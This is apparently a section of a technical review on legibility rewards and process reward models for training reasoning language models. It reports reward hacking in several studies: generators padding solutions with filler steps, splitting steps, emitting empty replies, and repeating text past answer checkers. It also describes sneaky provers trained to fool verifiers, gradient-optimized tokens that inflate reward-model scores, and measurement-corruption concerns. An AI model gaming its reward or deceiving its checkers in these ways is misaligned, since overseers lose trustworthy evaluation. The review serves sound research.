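Researchers can also use transfer as a reward, so that a generator learns to write reasoning that a weaker model can continue. In one method, the weaker model finishes the generator's solution from a random point. In another, the two models take turns writing the solution. An older method instead rewards solutions that a weaker model can check. Only that method's developers tested the results on people.

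### Adding another model's success to the reward

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, call their method Reinforcement Learning with Transferable Reward (RLTR). The generator first writes a complete solution, as in answer-only training. RLTR then cuts the solution at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length, and a smaller, frozen completer continues once from the cut. The generator's reward is

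reward = a × A + t × T + format reward

where A is 1 if the generator's own answer is right and 0 otherwise, and T is the same for the completer's answer. The format reward encourages well-formed output. The researchers set a to 0.1 and t to 1, so the completer's success counts ten times as much as the generator's own.

Leaving the format reward aside, a wrong solution therefore earns 1.0 if the completer rescues it, while a right solution earns only 0.1 if the completer fails to finish it. Take the faulty cinema solution, with four steps of equal length and the same invented success rates as before. A random cut leaves one complete step a third of the time, two steps five times in twelve, and three steps a quarter of the time. Ignoring partial steps, the average value of T is

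(1/3 × 0.75) + (5/12 × 0.875) + (1/4 × 0.125) = 0.65

Suppose the completer always succeeds after the third step of a correct version. That version earns 0.86 for transfer and 0.1 for its answer, or 0.96 in total. The wrong solution earns about two thirds as much, whereas answer-only training would give it nothing. It therefore gets some credit for its two good steps, but GRPO spreads that credit over every token, including those in the mistake.

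GRPO scores solutions relative to one another, so a prefix gains nothing just because the completer could have solved the problem unaided. The prefix has to help the completer more than the generator's other prefixes do.

Unlike VinePPO, RLTR draws only one continuation per solution and uses a smaller model to generate it. Lee and colleagues report that this adds about 7% to the computation in each training step.

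### Results with Qwen models

The main experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 3,000 of the harder MATH problems, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the completer. The comparison run trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same problems but rewarded only the answer and the format. Each cell below gives the average accuracy of a single solution, then the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 solutions.

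| Test | Starting model | Answer-only training | RLTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.0% / 82.6% | 76.2% / 82.2% | 77.0% / 84.2% |
| GSM8K | 89.1% / 93.3% | 89.4% / 92.9% | 92.0% / 94.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 46.2% / 60.8% | 52.8% / 61.7% | 53.5% / 67.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8% / 16.7% | 11.6% / 18.9% | 14.8% / 21.1% |

Answer-only training made single solutions more accurate on every test, but it made the vote slightly less accurate than the starting model's on MATH-500 and GSM8K. RLTR improved both kinds of accuracy on all four tests. It also did better on GPQA's science questions, averaging 34.8% accuracy against 33.0%.

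The gains are smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a 3.6-point improvement over answer-only training on MATH-500 for a vote over 64 solutions, but that is the gain for 16 solutions, and the gain for 64 is 2.0 points. Average accuracy improves by 0.8 points, or by 0.2 using the 76.8% that another table in the paper reports for answer-only training. The AMC competition set has 40 problems and the AIME set has 30, so the voting gains amount to about two problems on AMC and less than one on AIME. The researchers averaged three rounds of sampling, which doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

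The voting gain also depends on how the generator's and completer's answers are weighted. With equal weights, the vote over 64 solutions reached 82.0% on MATH-500, no better than answer-only training. The team compared four pairs of weights on MATH-500, so the 84.2% result may be partly fitted to that test.

RLTR's speed is more impressive. It reached 76.2% on MATH-500 after 40 training steps, while answer-only training needed 100, so RLTR used 57% less computation in total, even counting the extra continuations.

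The faster learning may not come from clearer reasoning, though. Answer-only training provides no signal on a problem that the generator always solves, but RLTR still can, because the completer may finish some of those solutions correctly and fail on others. The paper doesn't include a run in which a frozen copy of the generator writes the continuations, which would show whether the help comes from a different, weaker model or just from an additional reward.

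### Results with Llama models

The results are less favourable when either model comes from Meta's Llama family. All the figures below are for MATH-500.

| Generator | Completer | Average accuracy | Vote over 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | None (answer-only) | 76.2% | 82.2% |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen 3B | 77.0% | 84.2% |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen 1.5B | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 7B | Llama 3B | 74.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama 8B | None (answer-only) | 50.0% | 59.8% |
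| Llama 8B | Llama 3B | 45.0% | 63.4% |

With a Llama completer, the Qwen generator did worse on both measures than it did with answer-only training. Changing the completer's family should matter less than this if the reward taught a generator to write reasoning that any capable reader could follow. Roytburg and colleagues had also found that Qwen completers favoured generators built on Qwen models.

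However, the Llama completer might just be a poor one. Average accuracy fell in both runs that used it, including the one where the generator was also a Llama model. Pairing a Llama generator with a Qwen completer would help separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report that combination. With the Llama generator, the vote's accuracy rose by 3.6 points while average accuracy fell by 5, so a user who samples only one solution would be better off with answer-only training.

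### Did the reasoning become clearer?

Lee and colleagues describe RLTR's reasoning as interpretable, but they tested it only on other models. They cut solutions at various lengths and had the 3-billion-parameter completer continue them. The completer succeeded more often with prefixes from RLTR than with prefixes from answer-only training, and the advantage was particularly large when it saw only the first 10% to 30% of a solution. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that RLTR's early reasoning is more informative.

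A generator that stated its answer early would produce the same pattern. The reward does not discourage this, and the cut during training always keeps at least the first 30% of a solution. The generator could even raise its chances of reward by giving the answer early and then checking it at length, so that more cuts fall after the answer. There is no evidence that RLTR's generator learned to do this, but the study did not test it with stated answers removed.

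The paper also compares two correct solutions to one problem. The task is to add 1/(j + k)³ over all positive whole numbers j and k, and express the sum in terms of p, the sum of all 1/k², and q, the sum of all 1/k³. The answer-only model's solution replaces j + k with n but later writes j + k again where n belongs. RLTR's solution is tidier, but one pair of solutions can't show a general improvement. A completer would probably also reach the right answer, p − q, from the untidy version, in which case the transfer reward would not have penalized the slip.

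### Taking turns at every word

In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) have the generator, or *senior*, write each training solution together with a weaker, frozen model called the *junior*. They adapted the idea from chess, where a program can learn to play well alongside a weaker partner. Both models see the problem and the text so far, and a fair coin flip decides which one writes each new word.

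Training rewards the generator when the pair's final answer is right. If the junior can't continue the generator's reasoning, it is likely to make an error and the pair will lose the reward, so nobody has to define clear writing in advance.

The team tested this on GSM8K with two versions of Llama 2 7B. The generator had been fine-tuned on GSM8K and solved 39% of the test problems. It had also learned the dataset's notation, which repeats each calculation inside double angle brackets. The junior was the ordinary chat version, which didn't use the notation and solved 24%.

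Before tandem training, the notation appeared in 99% of the generator's answers. It disappeared within 20 updates. In a control run, the team applied the same training method to solutions that the generator wrote alone, and the notation stayed at 99%.

The generator's own accuracy had fallen to 33% by then and later settled at around 30%. Working with the junior was probably not the main cause, because accuracy also fell in the control run, from 40% to 34%. The training method discarded wrong solutions, so the generator learned mostly from easy problems. In a later variant, the researchers made wrong solutions less likely instead of discarding them and gave less weight to the junior's words. Accuracy stayed at about 40%, and the notation still disappeared.

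These experiments don't fully show that taking turns taught the generator to write for its partner. In the main runs, training also made the generator more likely to produce the junior's words, so it could have dropped the notation by imitating the junior. The later variant gave those words a fifth of the normal weight, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

In another set of runs, the generator read the questions in English while the junior worked in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian. Within 50 to 80 updates, the generator was answering in the junior's language, so a person who asked a question in English could get the reasoning in Serbian. Tandem training adapts the writing to one partner, so it helps people only as far as they resemble that partner. West and colleagues did not test any solutions on human readers.

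### How a generator could avoid giving up control

*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to GRPO and competition mathematics. The generator and junior start as identical copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training updates only the generator, and only on the words it wrote itself, which rules out direct imitation of the junior.

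Jiao and colleagues argue that if the models could switch only between sentences, the generator could exploit this by never ending a sentence. Suppose a coin flip decides who writes each sentence of a 20-sentence solution. The junior should write ten of them on average. But if the generator writes one endless sentence as soon as it gets a turn, it keeps control until the end, and the junior writes only one sentence on average.

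As the generator becomes better than the junior, it can easily earn more reward by keeping control. The training would then be little different from answer-only training, and the long sentences would be harder for people to read. The paper argues this but doesn't report an experiment that tests it.

Switching models between words makes the trick much harder, because fluent text can't avoid starting new words. But mathematical formulas can run for a long time without a space, so the researchers also toss the coin whenever 32 tokens have passed without one. They chose that limit because it kept either model from taking over the writing in early runs. Avoiding punctuation wouldn't help a generator under RLTR, because the position of the cut depends only on length.

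### What tandem training with checked answers achieved

To test the trained generator, the team had it and the junior take turns writing whole reasoning steps, switching at every blank line. The accuracies below are the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts, averaged over four benchmarks. The last column shows the average of −log p over all tokens in text that the generator writes alone, where p is the probability that the junior gives to each token. Lower values mean the text is more predictable to the junior.

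| Training | Generator alone | Alternating with the junior | Share of accuracy kept | Junior's surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% | 0.129 |
| Answer-only, stopped at step 120 | 53.1% | 50.6% | 95.2% | 0.114 |
| Answer-only, strong penalty for departing from the junior | 50.2% | 49.2% | 98.0% | 0.114 |
| Tandem (step 120) | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% | 0.118 |

After tandem training, the generator working alone was about as accurate as after full answer-only training, and alternating with the junior reduced its accuracy by almost nothing. Its 2.3-point lead when alternating is about the size of the standard error on each score, but comparing the methods problem by problem removes much of that uncertainty. Across three of the four benchmarks combined, the lead was 1.9 points and statistically significant.

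The lead depends somewhat on how the models alternate. With eight attempts per problem, the lead was 3.1 points when the models took strict turns and 1.6 when a coin flip determined which model wrote each step. Training up to the chosen checkpoint took 9.4 hours, compared with 7.8 for answer-only training.

The last column of the table, which Jiao and colleagues call a measure of legibility, measures only how predictable the text is to the junior. Stopping answer-only training early made the text slightly more predictable than tandem training did, but accuracy was somewhat lower. Tandem training's advantage is combining fairly predictable text with high accuracy.

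Compared with answer-only training, tandem training made the text more predictable to the junior but less predictable to the generator itself, so the text doesn't seem to have become predictable by becoming repetitive. The gain in predictability to the junior was concentrated in steps that make sense only with the earlier text, such as "So L = 3 works". Steps that could stand on their own were about equally predictable under both methods.

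It is hard to tell whether people would find the text clearer, because the researchers didn't ask anyone to read the solutions. The generator used more connecting phrases, such as "This gives", after tandem training, and more headings, bold labels and horizontal rules after answer-only training. Both connecting phrases and headings may help a reader follow an argument. The researchers also caution that a successful handover doesn't prove the junior understood what came before, since it may have corrected errors or worked partly independently.

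### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Two years earlier, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, had trained a generator to write solutions that a much weaker model, called the *verifier*, could check. The verifier reads a complete solution and scores how likely it is to be right, without having to continue the reasoning.

Training a generator only to get high scores from a fixed verifier would teach it to fool the verifier. The researchers at OpenAI therefore trained the two models in alternating rounds. The verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The generator then played one of two roles, depending on its instructions. As the *helpful prover*, it had to write correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and as the *sneaky prover*, it had to write incorrect solutions that also scored highly.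 The next verifier trained on the sneaky solutions too, so the earlier tricks stopped working.

The most effective reward started from V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for other solutions to the same problem in the same role:

reward = V′ if V′ is above 0 and the solution suits the role

reward = −V′ if V′ is above 0 and the solution doesn't suit the role

reward = −1 if V′ is 0 or below

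A solution suits the helpful role if its answer is right and the sneaky role if its answer is wrong. Suppose the helpful prover's solutions to a problem have an average score of 2.0. A right solution that scores 2.5 gets a reward of 0.5, and a wrong one with the same score gets −0.5. A right solution that scores 1.9 gets −1, which is lower than the wrong solution's reward. As in RLTR, the other model's score can outweigh the correctness of the answer. The team also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier then didn't become steadily harder to fool.

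The verifier's ability mattered, as a completer's does. Training worked when the verifier was pretrained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the generator's compute. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and the generator was weak and hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the generator, the generator's solutions were accurate but hard to follow. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they couldn't rule out that badly chosen training settings were the cause.

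### Results with human readers

The team paid contractors to judge whether solutions to grade-school problems were correct, with a limit of 45 seconds per solution. The team first tested answer-only training. As training went on, the generator began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. The contractors became slower and made nearly twice as many errors as with solutions from less optimized models, according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

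The prover-verifier game had the opposite effect. Over successive rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they did as well as they had with solutions from the starting model, which had learned from derivations written by people. Meanwhile, the helpful prover got better at solving problems.

According to OpenAI, training the generator with a prover-verifier game achieved half the accuracy gain of answer-only training. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at 60% with the game and 80% with answer-only training. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. They say it may be overstated because they required the generator to work out the answer and explain it clearly in the same text.

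As the sneaky solutions became harder for the verifier to detect, the contractors also caught fewer of them. This suggests that small models and hurried people miss some of the same errors, which may partly explain why training against a small model might help people. The result is from a pilot study that the researchers describe as possibly flawed. In another pilot with the same possible flaw, they rewarded the generator only for the verifier's score, without the two roles, and found no significant change in the contractors' accuracy.

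This is direct but narrow evidence about people. It covers one set of easy problems, and the contractors only had to decide whether each solution was correct, not explain or continue it. The results also may not hold for RLTR or tandem training, because Roytburg and colleagues found that rationales that are easy to continue aren't consistently easy to check.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

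Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by training one model to find the answer and another to turn its work into a clear solution. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a *solver* on final answers alone and then froze it. A second model, the *translator*, rewrites each of the solver's solutions in a form that a small verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky version of the translator writes convincing solutions with wrong answers so the verifier learns to reject them.

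Because the translator keeps the solver's answer, it could produce a persuasive argument for a wrong one. The reward therefore changes sign when the solver is wrong, so that a more convincing solution earns the translator less rather than more.

The experiment used Llama 2 7B for the solver and the translator, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model as the verifier, and an enlarged version of GSM8K. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

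| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Standard prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The low score for the standard game may exaggerate the benefit of a separate translator, because the generator in that run had to write its checkable solution without reasoning privately first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the gap.

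They observed that the translations became shorter and better structured over two rounds of training, but they ran no experiments with people. Even if people find the translations clearer, the solver's own rationale is no easier to read than before, and a translation can reach the same answer by a different route.

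## How does training on these scores go wrong?

A generator trained on step scores learns whatever raises them, including habits that don't help it solve problems. The cause may be the labels, the reward model trained on them, or the rule that turns step scores into credit. Only a fault in the labels can be evidence against using continuations to score steps, so the description of each experiment below includes the source of its reward model's labels.

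### Adding steps that do nothing

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added step scores to answer-only training, which made the generator much worse. They trained the reward model on hard labels based on eight continuations per step from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 completer. The generator, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, received 5 points for a right answer, plus the reward model's score for every step.

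When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained generator wrote a list of very short steps. "Understand pattern" scored 0.98, "Find known numbers" 0.97 and "Solve" 0.93. It then kept adding steps of a single word or emoji. Some scored as little as 0.12, but each one raised the total, which reached 146.42. Five steps with scores near 1 give about as much reward as a right answer.

The labels contribute to this failure. A step like "Understand pattern" leaves the completer about as likely to succeed as before, so its hard label is almost always 1 on a problem the completer can solve. Human labels might not help much, because an empty step contains no mistake. Adding up raw scores is the larger problem, because it rewards any step that scores above zero.

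Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. *Clip* sets a threshold η and changes each score to

clipped reward = min(score − η, 0)

Steps above the threshold earn nothing and steps below it lose points, so extra steps can't raise the total. *Delta* gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets nothing, since the answer check already covers it. In the faulty cinema solution, the scores of 0.75, 0.875, 0.125 and 0 become −0.125, 0.75, 0.125 and 0. Reinforcement learning credits a step with all the rewards from that point on, and here those sums are 0.75, 0.875, 0.125 and 0. Each step therefore gets credit for its own score, however much filler follows. (Summing progress, by contrast, leaves only the final result.)

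The table shows accuracy on MATH, first when the generator always takes the most probable token and then when it samples.

| Reward | Most probable | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Answer only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Answer and outcome reward model | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Answer and raw step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Answer and normalized step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.7% | 27.1% |
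| Answer and normalized step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.4% | 12.8% |
| Answer and step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, but adding the repaired scores to answer-only training improved results by only about one point. Two simpler remedies, a fixed penalty per step and a reward divided by length, could still favour repetition in solutions that the team padded by hand.

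### Hiding a mistake among good steps

Averaging the step scores removes the direct reward for length, but it lets good steps make up for a bad one. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and the generator adds m steps with an average score of u, then

change in the average = m / (k + m) × (u − r)

For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 average 0.7. Adding four safe steps that each score 0.95 raises the average to 0.825, but the lowest score stays at 0.2 however many of these steps are added.

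Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, searched for edits that turn a correct GSM8K solution into a wrong one and still raise its score. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the final reward model from Zhang's team, which was trained on continuation labels that a judge model had confirmed. Padding the solution with plausible checks produced 44 successful attacks on the average step score, the largest of which raised it by 0.294. Only one attack raised the lowest step score. A reward model from the RLHFlow project had the same weakness, but its largest gain was only 0.005, so the size of the problem depends on the reward model as well as on the averaging. The researchers didn't train a generator to see whether it would learn to pad its solutions this way.

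### Splitting one step into many

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward model only to find the first error in a wrong solution. Its method, VPPO, gives every token in a correct solution a credit of 1. In a wrong solution, tokens before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. VPPO then subtracts the group average, as GRPO does, so a sound beginning no longer takes the full penalty for a later mistake.

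The reward model is again Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on continuation labels that a judge had confirmed. The first step to score below 0.8 counts as the error. On 1,700 ProcessBench solutions with wrong answers, this rule picked the correct step 63.2% of the time, an earlier step 25.0% of the time and a later step 7.3% of the time, and it found no error in 4.5% of cases. Liu and colleagues regard only the late choices as harmful, because those give credit to a mistake.

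The generator still learned to earn more credit by writing more steps, which it marks itself with "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. Suppose each step has 100 tokens and the first mistake comes near the end of the third. Credit covers the first 200 tokens. If the generator splits the third step into five steps of 20 tokens, only the last of these contains the mistake, so credit now covers 280 tokens. In one example, a generator trained this way took 26 steps to solve a problem about a linear function and its inverse, while one trained with the repair described below took four.

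Better labels wouldn't stop a generator from splitting steps to gain extra credit, because this works even if the reward model finds every error. Liu and colleagues instead withhold credit from the last n tokens of the good prefix, where n is the number of tokens in the question. If the question in the example has 80 tokens, credit in the split solution stops at token 200, and the extra step markers get no credit. A generator could still gain credit by splitting steps that are much longer than the question.

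The repair greatly reduced the number of steps and raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model's average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks from 34.4% to 35.4%. The next table compares the repaired method with other rewards on the same benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B base | Qwen3-8B base | Qwen3-4B instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (GRPO) | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Answer only, without dividing by the standard deviation | 34.0% | 37.0% | 43.3% |
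| Answer and average step score | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Answer and shortened good prefix | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

VPPO also drops GRPO's division of credit by its standard deviation within the group. The second row makes the same change to answer-only training, so it is the fairer comparison, and VPPO leads it by 1.0 to 1.5 points. One setting worked better for base models and another for the instruction-tuned one, and the comparison of settings used the same benchmarks. Rewarding the average step score was worse than answer-only training every time. Padding may partly explain this, since the average made up four fifths of that reward.

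### Stopping before the hard part

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that training leads some models to add many unnecessary steps and others to write extremely few.

In *Stop Summation*, Jie Cheng, Ruixi Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a generator on the sum of a reward model's step scores, and it learned to plan without solving the problem. One solution from the training run begins with three planning steps, followed by six calculation steps, some of them wrong. Adding up the scores made the planning more likely and the faulty calculations less likely. Training collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. The reward model was trained on PRM800K's human labels, so continuation labels can't explain the failure.

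*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes this failure to the sum, which lets a generator make up for wrong steps with a few high-scoring ones. PURE, the worst-step method mentioned earlier, is the remedy that Jie Cheng's team proposes. To make it work with ordinary training code, the team replaces each score rᵢ with

new score = rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/T)

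and sets T to 0.1, so that the lowest scores get nearly all the weight. The two cinema solutions compared earlier both had a raw total of 1.75. With the new scores, the wrong one totals 0.03 and the right one 0.77.

The team trained three Qwen2.5 generators on about 8,000 MATH problems. The table shows their average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Reward | 7B | Math-7B | Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
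| No further training | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Answer only | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Worst step only | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| Worst step, plus answers for a tenth of the problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

Worst-step rewards matched answer-only training and reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 with about 30% as many updates. The combined reward averaged 53.3% over the five benchmarks, but most of its lead over answer-only training comes from the 40 problems of AMC 2023, where it scored 82.5% and answer-only training scored 60.0%. Its average lead on the other four benchmarks is only 0.6 points.

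Scoring by the worst step also favours short solutions, because each additional step is another chance of a low score. If each step independently has a 10% chance of scoring badly, a one-step solution avoids a bad score 90% of the time and a ten-step solution only 35% of the time. In every run that used only the reward model, the generator's outputs eventually became an extreme case of this. In one run, answer accuracy dropped sharply at update 270 while the reward kept rising. The generator had begun to write "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The reward model processes text from left to right with no signal that the output has ended, so it detects no mistake.

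The results for worst-step rewards come from the best saved version of each generator. Someone training without reference answers would need another way to decide when to stop. Including answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable over the period when the team compared the methods.

Jie Cheng's team also saw the reverse of step splitting, in which the generator learned to write one enormous step. This happened in a variant that subtracted a baseline, the average score per step, from every step's score, which penalized solutions with more steps. The team fixed this by calculating the baseline per token. In both cases, the generator increased its reward by changing where steps began and ended.

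A generator can also produce reasoning that makes no claims that a scorer could check. In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train models on multiple-choice questions in law and medicine, without using continuation labels. A judge model identifies which options the reasoning supports, and the generator loses reward if these don't match its final answer. They warn that if the reasoning contains no explicit verdicts, the judge can't detect contradictions reliably, and training may favour superficial reasoning. They therefore begin with a short phase that rewards the generator for discussing the options one at a time, and also penalize reasoning from which the judge can't extract a verdict.

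### Writing text that the reward model likes

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily three open reward models can be fooled. Two, Skywork models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, predict the probability of success after each step, which is what continuation labels estimate. The third, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is meant to find the first wrong step and was trained on continuation labels that a judge had confirmed.

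Rewording a solution or making it longer usually changed the 7-billion-parameter models' scores by less than 0.1, so the models didn't simply reward length. Changes to the logic had less consistent effects. Pairing solutions with unrelated problems typically lowered the Skywork model's scores by about 0.8 but hardly changed Qwen's. Inserting false assumptions often lowered Qwen's score by nearly 1, but in many other cases barely changed it.

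They also used the reward models' gradients to find text that raises the scores of faulty solutions. Adding 100 optimized tokens raised the average score from the smaller Skywork model from 0.237 to 0.954, mostly with connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus" and with formatting. The same tokens raised its scores on unseen problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The larger Skywork model's score rose only from 0.287 to 0.352, and Qwen's fell. This doesn't show that one type of label is safer, because the two Skywork models predict the same quantity but their scores rose by very different amounts. The researchers also added the tokens after the solution for Skywork and before it for Qwen.

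Finally, the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on AIME 2024 problems using only a reward model's scores. The scores rose above 0.9 while fewer than 4% of the answers were right, and the team attributes 43% of the gain to style. Training with Skywork's scores produced elaborate but faulty reasoning, while training with Qwen's produced very short text that avoided errors by containing almost nothing, much like the empty replies in the PURE experiments. Qwen's resistance to optimized tokens therefore didn't protect it during training.

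AIME problems are extremely hard for such a small generator, which could learn little from them under any reward. The experiment shows that scores can rise without accuracy improving, but it is weaker evidence about training on problems the generator can sometimes solve.

### Reward models that fall behind the generator

A reward model learns from solutions that an earlier generator wrote. As training changes the generator, its solutions look less like those examples, and the reward model's judgments become less reliable. *Math-Shepherd*'s reward model, trained on continuation labels, lost its advantage over majority voting on MATH after one round of training. Tiwari and colleagues cite similar findings for reward models that score whole responses. In that work, over-optimization increased as responses moved away from the reward model's training data, and larger reward models delayed the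 decline but did not prevent it.

Several of these failures also took time to appear. Gao and colleagues' normalized scores seemed harmless after two epochs but had ruined the generator by the fifth. The PURE run went 270 updates before the empty replies became dominant. Neither study shows that staleness was the cause, because training may take time to expose a weakness that was there from the start.

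The obvious fix is to retrain the reward model on the generator's new solutions. This is easier with continuation labels than with human labels, and PRIME already does it using only final-answer checks.

Retraining can also target known attacks. When Shihab and Afrin fine-tuned Qwen's reward model on the attacks they had found, the share of new attacks that succeeded fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, and the largest gain from an attack fell from 0.333 to about 0.2. But fixing most known attacks can still leave a severe one, and a generator in training needs to find only one that works. In a simulation with 576 attack types of known severity, the researchers removed 96% of the types, and the worst remaining type was still 62% as severe as the original worst.

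### What fresh continuations fix

VinePPO replaces the trained reward model with continuations written by the current generator and credits each step with its progress. No published experiment repeats all the failures above with this method, so most of the table below is inferred from how the method works.

| Failure | With fresh continuations and progress | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Empty or repeated steps | Mostly disappears | A step that leaves the success rate unchanged earns nothing |
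| Splitting steps | Mostly disappears | The progress of the smaller steps adds up to that of the original step |
| Empty replies | Disappears | The answer check gives them no reward |
| Text that a reward model overrates | Disappears | There is no trained reward model to fool |
| Stale scores | Disappears | The current generator writes the continuations |
| Stating the answer early | Remains | The success rate jumps as soon as the answer appears |
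| Exploiting the answer checker | Remains | The same checker judges every continuation |

The improvement depends on both sampling new continuations and crediting steps for progress, because raw success rates would still reward steps that contribute nothing. If the new continuations come from a separate, fixed model, they could also become uninformative as the generator improves, as happens when a completer is too weak or too strong for the generator.

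Stating the answer early changes which steps get credit but not the solution's total progress, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. If the first step of the cinema solution states the correct answer and the success rate goes from 0.5 to 1, that step gets all the credit. Later steps get none as long as the answer stays the same, so training does nothing to make them correct or even relevant. A method like RLTR, which has another model finish the solution from a random point, can reward early answers more directly.

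At least one training run has collapsed after the generator exploited the answer checker. Jie Cheng and colleagues trained a generator on checked answers and on step rewards, which they doubled, from a reward model trained on human labels. At update 361, long and highly repetitive solutions began to pass the answer check, and training collapsed four updates later. The team tried to detect repetition and withhold the reward, but the generator learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed. Sampled continuations wouldn't have caught this, because the checker would have accepted them for the same reason. A reward model trained on such text might have caught it, so replacing a trained model with continuations also gives up a possible safeguard.

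The checker is even easier to pass on multiple-choice questions, because a guess can be correct. When Lin and colleagues trained a generator on law questions with answer rewards alone, accuracy rose, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the chosen answer went from 7% to 31%. Adding a general-purpose model as a step scorer didn't solve the problem in law, where consistency barely changed (from 69.3% to 68.2%) and accuracy fell from 58.5% to 54.7%. In medicine, consistency rose from 81.3% to 96.4%, but accuracy fell from 63.6% to 60.8%.

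### Do DeepSeek's reasons still hold?

DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 listed process reward models among the team's unsuccessful attempts because steps are hard to define and judge, and because learned reward models invite reward hacking.

Defining a step remains difficult. The generators in *Save the Good Prefix* and the PURE experiments exploited this in opposite ways, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method still depends on the generator's own step markers. VinePPO is less vulnerable because moving the step boundaries doesn't change the total progress, but someone still has to decide where to sample continuations.

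In mathematics, reward models and prompted reasoning models now find first errors much more often than the reward models of 2023 did. Liu and colleagues obtained useful training signals from a model that found the exact step only 63% of the time. The evidence from other subjects is weaker, with mixed results in law and medicine.

Reward hacking is still a good reason not to train on a reward model alone. Jie Cheng and colleagues call it inevitable in that setting, even with worst-step scoring. Checking answers makes hacking easier to control, but it also makes answer-only training possible, so step scores have to improve on that enough to justify the extra work. In the three studies with repaired scores, the gain over answer-only training was about one point for Clip and Delta, 1.0 to 1.5 points for VPPO and, without the AMC problems, 0.6 points for PURE's best generator. The added training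 time can be small. VPPO's reward model made each training step about 10% slower, although that doesn't include the work of producing its labels.

Published recipes still mostly rely on checking answers. Kimi K1.5, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used checked answers, as did DeepSeek-R1-Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, an open reproduction of DeepSeek's approach. In their 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues still describe comparing answers with references, or running tests on code, as the common setup. Methods such as PRIME and VPPO add step scores to that check. The experiments reported here used generators of at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether a repaired reward model would have helped at DeepSeek's scale.

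When a task has no exact answer, developers use learned reward models, written scoring criteria and judge models. Yang and colleagues warn that these rewards become easier to exploit as they rely less on independent evidence. Continuation scores can't simply replace them, because counting successful continuations requires a reference answer.

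## Do these scores supervise the reasoning or only the answer?

Safety researchers first proposed supervising reasoning because they wanted to trust AI systems even when nobody can check the results. *Thoughts on process based supervision* traces the idea mainly to the safety researcher Paul Christiano, through Holden Karnofsky and Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organization Ought.

### What researchers hoped for

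Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), part of Stuhlmüller and Byun's essay "Supervise Process, not Outcomes", distinguishes judging a system by its results from judging it by whether each part of its work is the right thing to do. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its deployment plan and its modules, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

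Ought gives two reasons for judging the process. Some important tasks, such as setting policy or forecasting decades ahead, rarely produce results that a system could learn from. And a capable system trained on results may eventually find it easier to corrupt the measurements, for example by compromising sensors, than to do the work.

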